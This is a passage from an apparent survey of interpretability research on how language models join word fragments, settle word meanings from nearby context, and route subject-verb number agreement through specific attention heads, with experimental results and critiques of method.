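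They then used AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to check whether the tokens that most often precede a given token in web text receive high scores. The AUROC was 0.88 for head 7 and 0.40 for head 1, which favours copies of the current token.

Two of the terms that involve position favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. Combined with token matching, this preference would direct attention from a fragment to its likely partner just before it. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the weights does not explain how the model attends less to the preceding token when a word is intact and needs no joining.

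Llama 2-7B makes such a distinction. Kaplan and colleagues studied 5,571 two-token words and found that, in the first two or three layers, the last fragment attends much more to the token before it than an intact word does. In later layers it attends less. By then the first fragment may be of little further use.

### Longer words and single characters

Llama 2-7B needs more layers to join words split into more fragments, but not many more. Busigin and Pinter replaced the whole residual stream at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer where this closed 80% of the gap. That was Layer 2 for words of two fragments, Layer 5 for three, and only Layer 6 for six.

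Distance matters as well as the number of fragments. When three-fragment words differed in their middle fragment instead of their first, the threshold was at Layer 3.

The middle fragments pass information about the beginning of a word to its last fragment. "Ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion" differ only in their first fragment, so any difference between their states at "ic" and "ipa" must come from what attention has copied there. Busigin and Pinter took the successful word in each such pair and replaced its middle states with those from the failing word. Canonicity at the last fragment fell, so some of that fragment's information about the beginning of the word had come through the middle ones.

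Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it. Replacing all the middle states at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. In five-fragment words, the drop from replacing them together was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing them one at a time, so the other positions partly compensate when one is disrupted. These parallel routes may be why each fragment after the third requires less than one extra layer.

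In the extreme case, each fragment is a single character. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters. On an easy science test, Gemma-2-9B lost only 3.5 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.3, but Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8.

Yang and colleagues counted an original token as recovered if it appeared among the five closest matches to any character's state at a given layer. At the best layer, Gemma recovered about 96% of the tokens and Qwen a little over half. Qwen missed mostly longer tokens. It recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters.

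To test whether attention joins characters into tokens, the researchers prevented the characters of each token from attending to one another in the first five layers. All three models then recovered fewer tokens. Blocking this attention from an early layer through the last layer substantially reduced accuracy on the questions, while blocking it only from a late layer onward had much less effect.

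A second intervention removed each recovered token's direction from the states of its characters, and it also did the most harm when it began early. In the Llama model, only about a quarter of the tokens had been recovered in the early layers, but removing them there did a lot of damage. Most of the others appeared in the middle and late layers, where removal had little effect. A high recovery rate late in a model therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model uses the recovered tokens.

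### The depth depends on how the model encodes position

Busigin and Pinter repeated their tests on twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention moved information from the first fragment, and MLPs in the same or slightly later layers produced output that mattered for the word. The number of layers involved varied with how the model represents position.

GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT use learned absolute positions, meaning they add a separate learned vector for each position. Rotary embeddings (RoPE) instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the attention score reflects the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, the scheme in BLOOM, lowers the attention score more the farther apart the two tokens are.

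For words split into two fragments, models with relative position encodings closed 80% of the gap by Layers 1 to 5, depending on the model, and those with learned absolute position encodings did so by Layers 5 to 10. The table shows eight of the twelve models, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Position scheme | Layers in model | Depth for 2 fragments | Depth for 4 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
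| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 14 |

Size and total depth do not explain the difference. Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B both have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, but OPT takes until Layer 10 and Pythia only until Layer 3. Pythia and OPT also have different tokenizers and training data. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share both and still differ in the same direction, although GPT-J is more than four times as large. No two of the twelve models differ only in their position scheme, so the evidence shows a consistent correlation with the scheme but doesn't establish that it causes the difference. BLOOM fits the pattern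 poorly on longer words, where it is as slow as GPT-2 XL.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative positions can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with absolute positions first has to work out which token that is. They have not tested this, and Kamoda and colleagues' results complicate it, because the first layer's weights in GPT-2 small already favour nearby tokens even though the model uses learned absolute positions. The explanation could still hold if the model needs a head that singles out the token immediately before, rather than one that favours nearby tokens in general.

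### Does the MLP look up a stored word?

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the MLPs retrieve whole words from storage. They found that some MLP outputs resemble the full word's embedding a few layers before the residual stream does. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and removed only the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had almost no effect.

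That result is a little circular, because they removed the outputs that pointed towards a word and then checked whether the stream still pointed towards it. A second test avoids this problem by measuring how often the model names the right capital city when the country's name is split in two. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy from 88% to 74%, and removing the ones that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%, so the model evidently uses these outputs. However, the test doesn't show whether the MLPs retrieved the whole word or worked it out from the fragments, because their outputs would resemble the word either way.

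Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes the word continuously. They multiplied the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last fragment by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, the normal setting, and declined at higher values. Because they found no step or threshold, they conclude that the MLP does not retrieve a discrete entry.

I don't think the test can rule that out, because it changes the MLP's output after the MLP has done its work. Suppose the MLP did fetch a fixed vector v from a table, and the rest of the stream were a vector r of the same length at right angles to it. Ignoring later layers, the similarity between r + αv and the normal state r + v would be

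| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

This also rises smoothly to α = 1 and then declines, even though the retrieval was entirely discrete. A more informative test would be to vary the MLP's input, for example by blending the attention signals from "po" and "err" in different proportions, and check whether the output changes gradually or jumps from one word to the other.

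The two accounts may also be closer than they sound. Much of the talk of retrieval goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who write the MLP as

MLP(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Each row of K is a key that responds to some pattern in the input, and the matching row of V is the value that the key adds to the output. In the 16-layer model they studied, a typical input activated 10 to 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and the output was the weighted sum of all their values. In at least 68% of cases, the token that this sum ranked highest was not ranked first by any single value. Kaplan and colleagues likewise call the inner lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors to form a word. The literal lookup tables that some newer designs add to a model work quite differently.

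Earlier work on phrases found the same kind of sharing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for neurons in the Pythia models that respond to "social security" but not to either word in other phrases. It found many, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because the three had few other triggers in common. So the weights can store something specific to a phrase without dedicating any single neuron to it.

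Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested the simplest way a word's representation could follow from its parts, which is by addition. They ran "li" and "mit" through a model separately, added the two states at each layer, and checked whether the sum pointed to the state for "limit". Before comparing, they applied a single rotation fitted on 2,745 other words.

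Addition worked well at nearly every depth in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, and until the later layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked moderately well for the raw embeddings but failed almost immediately after that. When Peng and colleagues ran the two fragments through the model together, so that attention could connect them, the sum matched the whole word well in the Llama models' middle layers too. They suggest that the Llama models either combine fragments in a non-linear way or rely more on memorised words.

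In every model, addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for words without them, such as "dog". We would expect this difference if models compose the words they can and store the rest. It also makes it unlikely that either lookup or composition alone explains how all models handle all words.

### What happens to the fragments

Once the last position represents the whole word, the model may no longer need information about the pieces. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from the state at one position. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", where they had expected to find information about "Star", the probes became much worse at identifying both the preceding tokens and the last token itself. The researchers place the drop at around layer 10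 of 32. They found the same pattern at the ends of ordinary multi-token words but not at other tokens, and named it token erasure.

They regard erasure as the footprint of a process that forms words, and used it to search for the model's implicit vocabulary. For a sequence of n tokens that ends at position q, their score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where δ(t, i) is the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the true token i places away. The sum covers every position t in the sequence and the two tokens before it (i = −1 and −2). The sign is plus if the forgotten token lies inside the sequence and minus if it lies outside. A sequence therefore scores highly if its tokens lose information about one another but not about the text before it.

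The score is a poor word detector. On 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences it picked out for Llama 2-7B were multi-token words or names, but it found fewer than 2% of all the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, so more ordinary words are already single tokens. Some of the other Llama 3 sequences were plausible units of a different kind, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding".

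"Erasure" may also be too strong a word, because a linear probe can fail when information has only changed form. Peng and colleagues fed models one token at a time and trained a probe to predict the length of the word. Its accuracy fell in the middle layers and recovered near the end. Because the input had only one informative token, attention could not have retrieved the length from another position, so the middle layers must have contained it in a form that the probe could not decode. The information about fragments in Feucht and colleagues' experiments could also have changed form. Evidence of clean-up, where a later component writes the negative of an earlier output, would make a stronger case that the model removes it.

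### Predicting failures, and words that are never one token

If the early layers join the fragments, their states should already show whether the attempt will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the 20% of splits with the highest canonicity and the 20% with the lowest, averaged each group's states after Layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. The position of a new state along this direction predicts the outcome with an AUROC of 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time.

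A probe trained on words in Wikipedia sentences scored 0.97 on such words. The probe trained on isolated words still scored 0.91 on new words in sentences. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in context. Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits, so these scores cover only clear successes and clear failures. A probe tested on every split would presumably do worse.

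The main limit of their study is the choice of words. Measuring canonicity requires an intact form for comparison, so every word they tested also exists as a single token, which is how the model normally receives it. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no single token. Joining matters most in practice for these words, and the model might handle them differently because it has had to learn them from their fragments. Low canonicity also does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the word, since a state could differ from the reference and still support sensible predictions.

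The best evidence for words that the tokenizer always splits comes from Patchscopes. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used it on fourteen languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Joining is especially important in some of these languages. Odia text, for example, takes about ten times as many tokens as the same content in English.

They found that models tend to build words from left to right. "Layla" enters as the tokens "L", "ay" and "la". In the first layer, the state on "ay" can already be decoded as "Lay", and by the fifth layer the state on "la" can be decoded as "Layla". This stepwise merging resembles the relays in artificially split words, but decoding a state does not show which heads or MLPs produced it. Busigin and Pinter's paired test would need a substitute for the single token that "Layla" lacks.

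## Using nearby context to settle what a word means

The word "bank" usually enters a model as a single token, so the early layers don't have to join fragments. But its embedding is the same in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", so the model has to use the surrounding words to tell the two meanings apart.

Because of the causal mask, the state at "bank" can include information about "river" in "the river bank" but not in "the bank of the river". An experiment on how early in the layers context changes a word's representation therefore needs sentences where the clue comes before the word.

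### How early the two meanings separate

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the states on the same word in two sentences. Some of the words had unrelated meanings, like "bank", and others had related ones, like "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. The table gives the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two states for words with unrelated meanings, as a mean for GPT-2 and a median for the other two models. Layer numbers start at 0.

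| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 0.07 (0–3) | 0.22 (4–8) | 0.17 (9–11) |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 0.48 (0–6) | 0.55 (7–16) | 0.48 (17–27) |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | 0.38 (0–14) | 0.63 (15–48) | 0.42 (49–63) |

In all three models, the states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. In Llama, most of the distance had already appeared in the first quarter of the layers.

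They also used activation patching, swapping the two sentences' states at one layer. They then checked how many of the top ten predicted tokens matched the predictions for the sentence that the inserted state came from. The match was 23 to 34% after early swaps, 66 to 79% after middle swaps, and at least 95% after late swaps. The early swaps may have had no effect, because the researchers had chosen pairs whose predictions could already overlap by up to 40%. After an early swap, later layers can still restore the original context by attending to the words of the original sentence. The late result is almost inevitable if the swap is at the position that makes the prediction, since few layers remain to change it.

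A more serious problem is that some of the sentences put the clue to the meaning after the ambiguous word. One pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". When these models process "bank", the only context available is "The" in the first sentence and "I need to go to the" in the second, so the distance between the two states can't reflect rivers or money. One of the patching examples pairs "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing". The states on "bank" are identical, so swapping them would do nothing. Other pairs put the clue first, as in "The grizzly bear caught salmon", but the distances in the table still mix differences in meaning with differences in whatever came before the word.

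Probes give less direct evidence, and their results differ on the depth. According to the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that information about word meaning peaks around layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama 2. Lad and colleagues' word-sense probes did best near the middle of other models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measures how far a shared word form dominates the similarity between states. In GPT-2 this index falls from 0.74 at layer 0 to 0.45 at layer 4, barely changes until layer 9, and ends at 0.29 in layer 11. By that measure, about two-thirds of the separation happens in the first five of 12 layers.

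### Heads that attend to the clue

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, avoided the ordering problem by using only nouns with the clue directly in front, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how related the noun's two meanings were in each of 504 such pairs. At every layer, the researchers measured the cosine distance between the noun's two states, then calculated how much of the variation in the human ratings these distances explained (R²).

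They tested nine Pythia models. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, reached an R² of 0.15. The 410-million-parameter model reached 0.52, and the best, with 6.9 billion, reached 0.60, slightly below the 0.64 that represents agreement between people.

Pythia's developers also released checkpoints, copies of each model saved at many points during training. R² jumped around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000, and the smallest model was close to its final score by step 2,000. At about the same time, a few attention heads began to attend strongly from the ambiguous noun to the clue. In the smallest model, which has six layers of four heads, the two clearest cases were heads 1 and 2 of layer 3 (counting from 1). Head 2 eventually placed 76% of its attention on the clue. In the 410-million-parameter model, which has 24 layers, most of the candidate heads were in layers 1 to 4, but a few were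 in layers 22 to 24.

A head that attends from "lamb" to "marinated" might just attend to whatever token comes before. To check, Rivière and Trott inserted filler, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the smallest model, head 2 then attended mainly to "of", while head 1 still attended to "friendly". When they moved the clue into a verb, as in "He swung the bat", mostly different heads attended to it. The larger model had heads that still attended to the clue after either change, including two in its first layer. The six heads that did best across all the tests were in layers 1, 2, 4 and 6.

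So a model of modest size can start adding information from "river" to its representation of "bank" in the first layer. The heads there read only raw embeddings, which limits how well they can select relevant words. Rivière and Trott did not test whether the same heads attend to "marinated" in "marinated pork", where "pork" is unambiguous. The heads may collect modifiers for any noun, with disambiguation as one of the benefits.

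To test whether the models needed these heads, the researchers set the heads' query and key matrices to zero, so that the heads could no longer attend to positions based on content. As controls, they did the same to other heads in the same layers. In the smallest model, ablating the two target heads lowered R² by about 0.03 more than ablating the controls, a large loss for a model that only reaches 0.15. In the 410-million-parameter model, the extra loss from ablating the six best heads averaged about 0.001 across layers. It was largest in the first twelve layers, and by the last ones the researchers could not distinguish it from the effect of the controls.

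The larger model has 384 heads, so other heads may do the same job, or later heads may retrieve the clue again. Either would explain why the damage fades with depth. Because the damage fades, the strongest evidence that these heads matter comes from a model that is poor at the task.

The layer numbers also depend partly on chance. Rivière and Trott repeated the attention analysis on nine more copies of the smallest model, each trained from different random starting weights. The head that attended most strongly was in layer 3 in roughly half of the copies and in layer 4 in the rest.

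### Which properties of a word are easiest to decode, and where

Disambiguation is one part of what a model works out about a word. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) examines 58 other properties, including how common a word is, how concrete it is, how pleasant people find it and how strongly they associate it with smell. Five of the ten models studied were large decoders of the kind this survey covers, including Gemma-3-27B (62 layers) and Qwen3-32B (64 layers). The other five were encoders such as BERT, which can read the words on both sides of a word.

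They trained a linear probe for each property at each layer and scored it by selectivity, the R² on the real values minus the R² on shuffled ones. They obtained each word's state in three ways: by giving the model the word alone, by putting it at the end of the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging its states over 50 sentences from the web.

Both kinds of context made every property easier to decode, with a median gain in selectivity of about 0.11. They also changed where in the network the properties seemed to be located. For isolated words, selectivity peaked more sharply and in later layers, while for words in context it stayed at 80 to 90% of its maximum through much of the network. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model.

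The question is the same for every word, so it gives the model no information about "bank" in particular. The gain must come from a change in how the model processes the word. The 50-sentence average has a different limitation. It mixes river banks with savings banks, so it measures what "bank" usually means and is of little use for learning how the model settles the meaning in one sentence.

Across models, word frequency and similar properties tended to peak earlier than concreteness, pleasantness and social meaning. Tikhomirova and Wulff summarise each property's depth by a centre of mass,

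centre = Σ (l/L) · Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

where l is the layer, L the number of layers and Δₗ the amount by which selectivity at layer l exceeds that of the worst layer. Subtracting the worst layer makes small differences count for a lot. Take a four-layer model in which one property has selectivities of 0.50, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.50, and another has 0.50, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.54. Their centres are 0.60 and 0.79, although the two properties never differ by more than 0.04 at any layer. The order of the properties is fairly consistent between models, but it would be wrong to picture frequency in the early layers and pleasantness in the late ones.

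When a word was split into several tokens, Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged the states on all of them instead of using only the last one. For decoder models, this might make some properties look harder to decode, or change the layer where they are easiest to decode.

### Separating what the context supplies from what the word supplies

If a model's internal states on "bank" differ between two sentences, the context must be the cause, because the token is the same. "River" might leave the same trace on any word that follows it, or the model might combine it with "bank" in a way that depends on both words. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, found a way to distinguish these possibilities for grammatical categories. They studied 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. They used three Pythia models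 and three models trained on BabyLM, a much smaller collection of child-available text. All six models had 12 or 24 layers.

They averaged the states on all the noun uses of "walk", and separately on all its verb uses, and split each average into four parts:

M(walk, verb) = μ + α(walk) + β(verb) + γ(walk, verb)

Here μ is the overall mean, α is what "walk" has in common across its uses, and β is what verbs have in common. The remainder, γ, is whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb. It is nearly zero at the embedding layer, where both uses begin with the same vector, and it grows with depth.

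The next step was to ask how much of γ a model could get by carrying the context forward. Houghton and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the state on a word from the state on the word before it. They fitted it on other words, so it could learn what "to" typically passes on to its neighbour but nothing about "walk". Applying the map to the states just before each use of "walk" gives a predicted remainder γ̂. The context-explained share is the squared cosine similarity between the prediction and the real thing:

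context-explained share = (γ̂ · γ)² / (‖γ̂‖² ‖γ‖²)

The rest is the word-built share. If the cosine similarity is 0.4, for example, the context explains 0.16 and the word-built share is 0.84.

At the deepest layer, the share explained by context was between 0.08 and 0.21, and the remaining 0.79 to 0.92 was word-built. Using a more flexible, non-linear map changed these shares by no more than 0.03. In the BabyLM models, the context share reached 0.44 a quarter of the way up the layers and then fell. In Pythia, it was small throughout.

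The term "word-built" is slightly misleading. The verb use of "walk" differs from the noun use only because of the words before it, so all of γ depends on context. The word-built share is the part of γ that a generic carry-over can't predict, presumably because the model processes the same context differently for different words.

These shares also describe only γ, a small part of the whole state. Houghton and colleagues attribute 19 to 38% of the variation between token states at the deepest layer to the word, 1 to 3% to its grammatical class and 2 to 8% to the interaction between them. The remaining 56 to 72% is specific to the context in which the word appears, so calling words in these models "80% word-built" would be nearly the opposite of what they found.

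The context's share falls with depth in the BabyLM models, although the usual account of a simple shift from lexical to contextual processing would lead us to expect it to grow. The early layers in those models seem to copy context forward in a more general way, and later ones combine it with the particular word. This may not be how models handle "bank", since Pythia doesn't show the same fall, and telling a noun from a verb is a coarser distinction than telling a river bank from a savings bank.

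### Cutting the context to a few tokens

The experiments so far compare different contexts. Another approach keeps the nearby words and removes everything before them. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They proposed that roughly the first 10 to 20% of layers specialise in local text, and that later layers bring in context from more than about ten tokens back. They reasoned that raw tokens are messy, so it makes sense for a model to clean them up before using more distant context.

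Researchers took passages from the Pile and recorded the residual stream at a token. Then they cut the passage down to the last few tokens, ran the model again and compared the two states at every layer. Since all states share a large common component, they subtracted the average state before taking the cosine similarity. If the early layers used only local text, the similarity would be 1 there and fall in later layers.

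With five tokens of context, the similarity was highest in the early layers. It fell gradually from layer 0 to about layer 10 (of about 32), then mostly levelled off. Even at layer 0 it was below 1, and with ten tokens it was still usually not close to 1. Nanda and colleagues call this pattern a "soft specialisation".

The first layer evidently makes considerable use of the nearest words. Cutting the context to the current token alone gave a much lower similarity than keeping five tokens, even just after layer 0. This rules out the explanation that removing context barely matters yet because the early state consists mostly of the current token.

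After layer 0, the representations of ordinary words and word fragments computed from only ten tokens of context were extremely similar to those computed from the full context. The similarity was lower for common words like "of" and "it", and much lower for punctuation. Nanda and colleagues guess that the model needs to join word fragments before it can do much else with them, while a comma can start gathering information from further back immediately. "Bank" would count as an ordinary word, so most of what happens to it in the first layer should depend on nearby words.

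A reader objected in the comments that the plot doesn't show specialisation by distance. The curves for different amounts of context fall in the same layers, and even the ten-token curve falls mostly in the early ones, which would suggest that early layers take in distant words too. A co-author of the post replied that five and ten tokens are both short-range, and that the claim is that early layers make less use of words a hundred tokens back. That is a fair reading of the hypothesis, but the experiment hardly tests it, because it never compares ten tokens with a hundred.

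The same reader pointed out that later layers are even harder to interpret because they can amplify a difference that arose earlier. Suppose that after layer 5, the full and shortened runs produce states of length 100 that differ by a vector of length 5, so their similarity is about 0.999. If the MLP in layer 12 responds to that difference by adding a vector of length 50 at right angles in only one run, the similarity drops to about 0.89. Layer 12 would appear to have brought in distant context, even though an MLP can't read any other position.

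The reader suggested measuring how far back the heads attend, which avoids the problem. Lad and colleagues later made a similar measurement in other models and found that early heads attend most to the nearest tokens, which supports the local hypothesis. A stronger test would be to block attention to distant tokens in one group of layers at a time to see which group matters.

Liu and Han (*ICA Lens*, 2026) found a similar trend in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They extracted directions from the residual stream and measured how much text is needed to activate each one. Directions in shallow layers tend to need little more than the token itself, while those in deeper layers tend to need more of the context. The objection about amplification applies here too, since a direction in a deep layer may depend on information that an earlier layer brought in from distant text.

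### Whether early means lexical and late means contextual

Context has an effect from the first layer, so it is wrong to say that early layers are lexical and only later layers are contextual. The first layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model already has heads that link a noun to its modifier, and removing the nearest few words changes the state after the first layer. The claim is more accurate if it is about how far away the relevant context is. For ordinary words, the context that matters in the first few layers seems to be mostly nearby, although the truncation experiment can't establish how far "nearby" extends.

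The second half of the claim has a different weakness, because information about the original word doesn't simply fade from layer to layer. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the current token at each depth of several Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two models built for comparing texts. The token was easy to identify in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. It then became easier to identify, before getting harder again near the end.

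They also gave the models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that reused most of its words but meant something else. Even in the upper layers, the models often placed the original sentence closer to the third sentence than to the paraphrase. This shows that a late state can still strongly reflect wording, but the test compared whole sentences, so it doesn't measure how well a model separates the two meanings of "bank".

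The layer at which a model settles the meaning of "bank" probably depends on how far away the clue is. Rivière and Trott never put more than a short filler such as "sort of" between the clue and the noun, so their results apply to "the river bank" and not to a passage that mentions a river fifty words earlier. An experiment could test whether more distant clues take effect in later layers by moving the clue back a few words at a time and recording the layer at which the model's representation of "bank" begins to change.

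## Attention heads that match verbs to their subjects

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with the plural "keys", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model that went by the nearest noun would predict "is" instead. Linguists call the misleading noun an attractor. Without one, as in "The keys are", a model could get the verb right just by knowing that "are" often follows "keys". With an attractor, the sentence tests whether the model can use a word further back and ignore a closer one.

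The model predicts the verb at "cabinet", the last position of the prompt. The state there starts out as the embedding of a singular noun, so information that the subject is plural has to arrive through attention. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, divide the task into three steps: recognising and storing the subject's number, carrying it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and producing the matching verb form. In the models studied so far, the first step begins in the earliest layers, and most of the other two happens in the last third of the layers.

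### Measuring how much a component restores

Most of the evidence comes from activation patching on minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the number or person of the subject. One prompt provides the clean run, whose verb form the researcher tries to restore, and the other provides the corrupted run. In each run, the contrast Δ is the logit of the clean verb form minus the logit of the corrupted one. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, define minimal-pair recovery as

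recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to keep the division stable. Suppose "The keys to the cabinet" gives "are" a logit 3 above that of "is", and "The key to the cabinet" gives it a logit 2 below. Copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises the contrast from −2 to 0.5. The recovery is then (0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.5. The head has restored half of the difference between the prompts, which in this case is enough to change the verb. A negative value means that the head pushes towards the wrong form.

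Yao and colleagues call the same fraction sufficiency. They also measure necessity, the share of the contrast that disappears when they replace a component's output with its average over many prompts.

### Reading number from the noun

"Key" and "keys" are usually separate tokens with separate embeddings, so a model can tell whether such a noun is singular or plural without any context. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how Pythia-70m does this. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a vector using a few features from a large learned dictionary, and found three features for plural nouns in the MLP output of layer 0, the first of the model's six layers. In Pythia, a layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding, and these features can't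 depend on the surrounding words.

To test whether the model uses such a feature, Solinsky and Pakhomov set its value on a plural subject to the value from the matching singular sentence. The model's predictions shifted towards singular verbs, and the opposite change shifted them towards plural ones. They measured the shift over 367 pairs of verb forms, because features unrelated to number would also affect a single pair such as "is" and "are". Changing one layer 0 feature on "dogs" in "the dogs that the woman sees" also greatly changed a feature at "sees" in layer 5, the last layer. That layer 5 feature helps the model select plural verbs.

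Removing a plural feature had more effect than adding one, and singular features had less effect than plural ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. They report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

Yao and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0. They identified ten MLP neurons that respond to plural subjects. The earliest, in layer 1, has an average activation of 1.80 on plural nouns, −0.12 on singular nouns and −0.10 on words that are not nouns. These neurons therefore respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that have no number.

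The other nine neurons are in layer 5 and layers 8 to 12. Yao and colleagues call all ten neurons "amplifiers" because MLPs continue to add information about grammatical number at the noun in successive layers. Much of the processing at the subject therefore happens in the middle layers.

Yao and colleagues left layer 0's MLP out of their circuit because averaging its output at the subject did too much general damage. The model's cross-entropy on the correct verb rose from 4.05 to 4.86, whereas the same change in layer 5 hardly affected it. They think this may mean that layer 0 constructs the number signal. But Lad and colleagues showed that models collapse without their first layer whatever the task, so the damage is weak evidence about number in particular. Solinsky and Pakhomov's test is more convincing because it changes one feature and leaves the rest of the layer's output in place.

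Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched the whole residual stream of Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers, numbered from 0. In their prompts, such as one that begins "The executive that embarrassed", a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Patching the state at the subject noun in the early layers strongly shifted the prediction toward the verb form that matches the new noun. This is almost inevitable in the lowest layers, where the state is little more than the noun's embedding and patching it amounts to swapping the word. A more informative result is that the main transfer of the noun's grammatical number to the last position doesn't happen until layer 13. Until then, the noun's position holds that information.

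### The head that carries number to the verb

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then patched individual heads at the last position. Head 7 in layer 13 (L13H7) had the largest effect, followed by L17H4 in the top layer. Another top-layer head, L17H7, reduced the model's preference for the correct verb.

The leading head in Pythia-1b also happens to be L13H7. On its own, it has a sufficiency of 68% and a necessity of 67%. Yao and colleagues also examined ten copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random starting points. The table combines their results for the Pythia models with Ferrando and Costa-jussà's for the Gemma models, with layers numbered from 0.

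| Model | Layers in model | Leading head | Share of layers below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m (ten copies) | 24 | In layers 16 to 23 | 83% on average |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | L13H7 | 81% |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | L13H7 | 72% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | L19H3 | 73% |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | L22H6 | 79% |

Every leading head is in the last third of its model. The exact location seems to depend partly on chance, since it differs between copies of the same model and can change during training. Pythia-1b had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about the subject to the verb. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head, though the model's performance on the task had barely changed.

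In Gemma 2B, L17H4 looks back from the verb's position and picks out the subject, but the more important L13H7 spreads its attention broadly over the prompt. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found that information about the subject reaches "that" and the next verb in the middle layers, so L13H7 may collect some of it from those words. In Pythia-1b, L13H7 reads the subject's grammatical number mainly from the subject itself, but also about half as strongly from the preposition, which would be "to" in the sentence about keys. Information about number has evidently already moved to the preposition before this head carries it the rest of the way, much as the middle fragments of a long word pass on information about its beginning.

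Yao and colleagues found a single direction in the 256-dimensional output of L13H7 that accounts for the head's effect on agreement. Swapping only the component along that direction had a sufficiency of 71%, slightly more than swapping the whole output. Swapping the other 255 dimensions had a sufficiency of about −3%.

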